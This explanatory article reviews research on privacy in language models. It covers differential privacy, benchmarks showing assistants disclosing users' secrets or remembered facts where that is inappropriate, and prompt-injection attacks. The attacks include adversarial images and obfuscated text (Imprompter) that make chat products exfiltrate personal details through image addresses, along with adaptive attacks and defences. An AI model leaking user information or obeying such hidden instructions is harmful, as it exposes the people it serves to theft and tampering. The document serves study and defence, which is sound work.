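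However, the noise-trained models in this comparison had no meaningful privacy guarantee. To match the other models' perplexity, the team had to use so little noise that ε was practically infinite. At an ε of about 7, the perplexity was 650, while the models in the comparison all had test perplexities of about 100 or less. So the experiment compares two heuristics. Real differential privacy raised this model's perplexity too much, though the model was a hard case because it had no pretraining. Mireshghallah later reported that starting from a good pretrained model makes a big difference to differentially private training.

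The new methods have no ε. They train the model to defeat one discriminator, or to separate texts by one measure of distance, and they set no mathematical limit on what a better attacker could learn. The model might also memorize a secret unrelated to its author's identity. Mireshghallah and colleagues explicitly assumed an attacker with limited computing power and background knowledge, and did not design the methods to stop membership inference. Researchers are still testing penalties of this general kind. *TRAP* (2026) compares several of them with older techniques such as dropout. One of these penalties keeps a model's predictions close to those of the base model.

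In *Style Pooling* (2021), Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick instead rewrote the text itself in a style pooled from several groups of writers to hide attributes such as the author's age.

### What counts as a record?

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, so someone has to decide what counts as a record. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues argued that no choice works in general for ordinary language. Mireshghallah and Shokri are among the paper's five authors, but Berg-Kirkpatrick is not.

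A single word or sentence is too small a unit to protect, because people seldom confine a secret to one sentence. The usual unit is everything one user wrote. But suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Removing Alice's messages leaves Bob's, and removing their whole conversation still leaves Bob's conversation with Charlie. In the Enron emails, Brown's team found an employee who had sent a colleague his wife's social security number. The wife had written nothing in the dataset, so protecting each user's own writing doesn't directly protect her.

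The guarantee extends to groups, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. If k people's records contain the same secret, the limit goes from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1, that is a factor of 2.7 for one person and about 22,000 for ten. This is a problem because widely shared information is often no less sensitive. For example, about 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publishing anything.

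Brown's team also rejected the main alternative, deleting private details from the text before training. Software can find a phone number in a standard format, but it may not recognize that a question about who will get the children reveals a divorce. One person also can't consent on behalf of everyone else whose secrets are in their messages. The team proposed training models only on text that people intended for the public. A model could then learn from one user's private text as long as only that user had access to the model.

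A defender of differential privacy can accept all of these examples and still reasonably reply that the guarantee holds however much the records overlap, and holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. No test based on known attacks can offer that, as the early results on masked models showed. How much the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one record. If a hospital treats everything it has written about a patient as one record, the guarantee covers most of what that patient would worry about. Brown and colleagues concede that the formal guarantee still holds, that the true leakage is often well below the proven limit, and that any given user is better off with differential privacy than without it.

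This answer seems right for patient records or search histories, where one can draw the boundary in advance. It is much weaker for email and chat, where drawing it would require knowing who told what to whom. Differential privacy is attractive partly because it isn't supposed to need that knowledge. Mireshghallah presented differentially private methods at her 2023 defence, but ended by asking "what is a record in practice?"

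### From training data to secrets in use

Mireshghallah writes that she turned to contextual integrity because formal guarantees for text often miss what people care about. In this theory, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects their doctor to have their medical history, but not to pass it to an insurer for marketing.

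An assistant may read a user's email or notes while it is working and then tell the wrong person what it found. Protecting training data can't solve this problem, because the assistant can do this even if it has memorized nothing. Mireshghallah built two tests of this problem after leaving Berg-Kirkpatrick's group, and Berg-Kirkpatrick is not an author of either.

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, introduced the first, ConfAIde. Shokri is a coauthor, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The test has four tiers:

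1. The model rates how sensitive ten kinds of information are.
2. It judges 98 situations in which someone collects information for some purpose.
3. It reads 270 stories in which one person confides in a second, who could later help a third by revealing the secret. It then writes what the second person should say.
4. It summarizes 20 meetings for everyone who attended. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, who joins later, and also mention something that everyone needs to know.

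GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 in the first tier and 0.10 in the third. GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten tries in 22% of the stories, and ChatGPT did so in 93%, although both had instructions to consider privacy. Crowd workers favoured revealing it in only 9 of the 270 stories. In the meeting summaries, GPT-4 leaked the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

The models often failed to apply relevant knowledge. When asked directly whether it was acceptable to share the secret, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer in only 6% of the stories. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, and it raised the share of GPT-4 summaries that left out the public information from 10% to 21%. In about half of the ChatGPT failures that the team examined, the response acknowledged the need for privacy and then revealed the secret. The exact percentages for meetings are less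 reliable because they come from 20 artificial transcripts and a search for exact words, which would miss a paraphrased leak.

### Assistants that remember their users

The second test, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), is for assistants that remember facts about their users. The work came from Meta, with Chaudhuri as the last author, and appeared at ICLR in 2026. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. For each task, they gave a model all of the person's facts. A typical task required about seven of them and made about 84 others inappropriate to share.

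The test has two scores. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all tasks and repeated attempts. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included. Both are needed, because a model that revealed nothing would have no violations but would be useless.

With one attempt at each task, GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each, it was 25.1%. This kind of rate can only go up with use. For example, a fact with a 5% chance of leaking in one message has a 23% chance of leaking in at least one of five. So the increase doesn't mean the model got worse at judging what to share, but a long-term user would still experience it.

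GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 58% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. GPT-5 was nearly as complete as Qwen-3 with far fewer violations, so models don't all face the same trade-off. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations mainly by making it share less of everything. Its errors were often about which details to share within the right subject. For example, it gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, but also some it didn't. Reasoning helped, unlike in the 2023 test. A version of Qwen-3 trained to reason had fewer violations than the ordinary version and was about as complete.

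GPT-5 also labelled which facts were appropriate for each task, which might have given it an advantage when it was tested. To limit such problems, the team had it answer as three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the cases where all the answers agreed. This leaves the clearest violations, but no human checked them against what people actually expect. Both tests also vary only some of the features Nissenbaum considers important, mainly the information, its recipient and its purpose. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises more broadly how researchers use the theory.

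Training can improve these results. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small Qwen-3 model's violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning meant to make a model more helpful can lead it to disclose private facts unprompted, such as a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company could therefore fine-tune an assistant without exposing any training data and still make it worse at protecting users' private information.

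## How can hidden instructions turn a model's tools against its user?

An assistant can leak private information because it misjudges who should receive it, or because an outsider has tampered with something it reads. Berg-Kirkpatrick worked on two papers about the second danger with Earlence Fernandes, a San Diego security researcher. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a model through images in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used mainly text in *Imprompter*, and their attack worked on commercial products.

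### What tools change

If someone misleads a chatbot that has no tools, it gives a wrong answer that the user can still read and ignore. A misled agent with tools can delete the user's email or send it to a stranger before the user has read anything.

The model only produces text. A program around it scans that text for commands in a fixed format, runs any it finds and hides them from the user. An attacker who can get the model to write one well-formed command therefore controls the tool, while the user may see only a normal reply. If the command is slightly malformed, the program ignores it and the user sees a stray line of code.

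The two papers have nearly the same threat model. The user is innocent, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The attacker supplies an image or text, perhaps by posting it on social media or on a web page that the agent will read. The attacker wants to compromise the confidentiality of the user's resources by extracting private data, or their integrity by changing or deleting something. The attacker has a full copy of the target model in the 2023 paper and a copy of a similar model in the 2024 paper.

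In the 2023 paper, Fu and colleagues pointed out that such an attack doesn't make a model do anything its safety training forbids. Deleting emails is a normal task for an assistant, and it's harmful only if the user didn't want them deleted. Training a model on broadly shared human values won't teach it what a particular user wants.

### A picture that triggers a command

Both attacks use numerical optimization. Unlike training, which adjusts the model, they keep the model fixed and adjust the input until the model's loss on the attacker's chosen command is low. For a picture, a computer makes many small changes to the pixels until the model is likely to output the command, without anyone writing an instruction into the picture.

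The attacker's image must trigger the command, but it must also look normal and keep the conversation looking normal. These aims compete, so Fu and colleagues minimized a combination of the loss on the command, the loss on the model's ordinary reply and the size of the change to the image. They optimized each image over many questions, since an attacker can't know what the user will ask.

They tested the attack on LLaMA Adapter, an open model that accepts images, using three pictures and five commands. The table shows how often the model wrote the whole command exactly as the attacker wanted. Each range spans the results for the three pictures.

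| Command | Questions about the image | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a longer email with a link | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Send the user's messages to the attacker | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The success rate of about 98% in the abstract holds only for the easier commands, and only when the user asks about the image. The last command was the hardest because the model had to copy the user's words into a web address, so the correct output differed in every conversation.

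These results are also the best of three attempts for each picture and command. Attempts that differed only in their random starting point could produce an image that worked almost every time or one that never worked. A real attacker would also keep the best image, so reporting the best result is a reasonable way to measure the danger, but it overstates how dependable the method was.

The team used structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures, to measure how well the images passed as normal. They considered pictures scoring 0.9 or more typically indistinguishable to people, and their images scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

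Three graduate students also judged whether the replies looked natural and reasonable. The share that passed fell from 48% without the attack to 37% with it for questions about the image, and from 86% to 77% for other questions. The 48% pass rate without the attack suggests that LLaMA Adapter was often poor at discussing pictures, which would make an odd reply easier to overlook.

When the team gave GPT-4 three ordinary replies and one produced under attack, it picked out the attacked one 83% of the time for questions about the image, compared with 25% for guessing. The team set this measure aside because it barely correlated with the human judgements. But the students had judged whether a reply was acceptable, while GPT-4 identified the reply that differed from what the model would normally have said. The attack was therefore detectable, even though a user would find it hard to notice.

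The team tested the images on only one model. They showed that such an image could exist, but in late 2023 the attack posed little immediate threat to commercial assistants.

### From pictures to unreadable text

*Imprompter* targeted real products. Mireshghallah was not an author this time, but the team thanked her for guiding them through a dataset from her work on what people disclose to chatbots.

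Text is harder to optimize than an image because a word can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Fu and colleagues adapted a search method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks. The method swaps fragments of text and keeps the swaps that make the desired output more probable. It produced strings of broken words and symbols from several languages, which look like a corrupted file to a person but which the model responds to as instructions.

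In the team's main example, a job applicant finds a prompt online that supposedly improves cover letters and pastes it into a chat. The model picks out the applicant's personal details and writes them into the web address of an image. When the chat page tries to load the image, it sends the details to the attacker's server. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the reply looks empty and the applicant assumes the prompt didn't work.

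Earlier attackers had also stolen data through image addresses, but with instructions in plain English. In *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024), written soon after the attack's release, the software developer Simon Willison considered the disguise to be the new part. The disguise matters most when a person will look at the text before using it, and would matter less on a web page that only an agent reads.

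The team optimized their text on open models and entered it into two products, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They tested it on 25 conversations about job, visa and other applications, with an average of 7.4 personal details per conversation. The last two columns below cover only the conversations in which the model wrote a working command.

| Product and text | Working command | Extracted terms that were personal details | Personal details extracted |
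|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, optimized | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, first optimized text | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, second optimized text | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

On Le Chat, 70.4% of the terms the attack extracted were personal details. The abstract reports a success rate of nearly 80% on Le Chat, but that matches the 79.8% measured on the team's local copy of a Mistral model. Both measurements are low estimates in one respect, because the attack also tried to capture the subject of the conversation and the measure counts those words as errors.

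Optimization made the command much more reliable on Le Chat, but it didn't help the model find personal details once the command worked. Combining the two columns shows that the optimized text leaked about 41% of all the details, compared with about 21% for the plain English. These figures are rough because there were only 25 conversations, but doubling the leak while hiding the text's purpose is a real gain for an attacker.

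A simpler version of the attack sent out keywords from ordinary conversations. It produced a working command in 85% of 98 conversations on Le Chat and 99% on ChatGLM.

The first optimized text for ChatGLM shows how much the method depended on having a similar open model. It triggered the command almost every time, but the command always sent a piece of the optimized text instead of the user's details. The team suspected that the product ran a much larger model than the open one they had used. They chose products partly because an open model of the same family existed, so their two successes are little evidence of how well the method would work on products without one. The tests also seem to have entered the text as the user's own message, so it is unclear how well it would work from inside a web page or email.

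The team also returned to images, using PaliGemma, a small open model from Google. Six images got it to write a working command containing keywords from the conversation 82–88% of the time. In 2023, a command that depended on the conversation had hardly ever worked. The model and exact task were different, but the team had also stopped limiting how much they changed the picture, which may explain much of the improvement. Similarity to the original picture fell to between 0.58 and 0.79.

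### Mistral's fix

The researchers reported the attack to Mistral on September 9, 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and four days later stopped Le Chat from loading images from outside addresses. The team confirmed that the fix worked. They contacted ChatGLM's developers on September 18 and, after several attempts to reach them, heard that they had begun working on the problem. The security company Bitdefender reported no evidence that criminals were using the technique.

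Willison argued that every chat interface should restrict images in this way. This fix is good because it works however cleverly an attacker words the text, but it only blocks leaks through images. The model still responds to the hidden instruction, and an agent that can browse or send email can leak data through those tools instead. In local tests, Fu and colleagues had already got an open ChatGLM model to send keywords through a browsing tool.

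They also considered filtering out text with high perplexity. Their attack texts had perplexities from about 1,900 to 57,000, whereas ordinary text scores below 10, so a filter would have caught these examples. They doubted that it would remain a good defense, because other researchers had found ways to disguise prompts without raising the perplexity, and some harmless, automatically tuned prompts also have high perplexity.

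Berg-Kirkpatrick and Fernandes do not seem to have published together since, as rankdblp's *Earlence Fernandes* page lists no later joint paper through 2025. Fernandes has continued to study prompt injection with Fu and others, according to dblp's *Earlence Fernandes* page.

### Prompt injection in 2026

The exact methods in the two papers are now dated. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attackers optimizing text gained little advantage over broad random search from calculations that require a copy of the model. Finding a single text that works across many tasks, as *Imprompter* tried to do, was especially hard. A more capable attacking model raised the success rate of such texts on GPT-5 from 0.4% to only 4.7%. These results may not carry over to images, which are easier to optimize than text.

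Attackers no longer need a copy of the target. They can have a capable language model write injections in ordinary language, observe how the target responds and try again. Closed products have therefore lost much of the protection they had in 2024.

Attackers who adapt in this way have also exposed weak defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect against fixed lists of attacks. They broke through them with success rates mostly above 90%. Automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both a defence that marks which text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Human testers also found hundreds of successful attacks.

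Models have since become better at resisting hidden instructions. By autumn 2026, attacks from a large public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, with Kamalika Chaudhuri as last author, asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent did one job while an attacker tried to make it use an unrelated tool. In one, an agent booking a tutoring session received text designed to make it record false health readings.

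The attacker was a group of AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%. Three open-weight models resisted in 1% each, including a newer model from the GLM family that *Imprompter* had attacked. When attackers had 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker attackers in at least 96% of scenarios but a copy of itself in 87%.

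These figures probably overstate the danger to users of Gemini products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google runs outside the model, and they used harmless goals, which are less suspicious to a model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts at each, which is still too often for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

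Visual attacks also remain effective. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a harmful page or download. After adapting the pop-ups to each defence, they got agents to complete the harmful action about 92% of the time on average. They excluded pixel-level changes like those from 2023, so their result doesn't show whether that attack would still work. They report that in an earlier benchmark, some detectors largely failed to spot imperceptible changes.

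### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Since even the best models sometimes fail, many researchers now try to limit the damage by design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is about this approach. One well-known design, which Willison proposed in 2023, has one model that can operate tools but never reads outside text, and a second that reads the text without access to tools. If the user asks for a summary of a web page by email, the first model requests the summary and the email, and an ordinary program inserts the summary into the email without showing it to the first model. Hidden instructions on the page could spoil the summary, but they couldn't add a second recipient.

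Other systems track where each piece of data came from and block it from going where it shouldn't. Such designs make agents less flexible. Users often want an agent to decide what to do based on what it reads, for example by carrying out the requests in a colleague's email, and a strict separation prevents that.

Ordinary program code can also check what a model produces. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a filter in the surrounding program let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test used planted secrets, which a program can recognize more easily than a stranger's personal details, and it did not cover the misuse of tools. Mistral's fix also worked because it didn't depend on the model noticing the attack. Fu and colleagues had recommended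 a similar approach in 2023, strict authorization of a model's access to tools.
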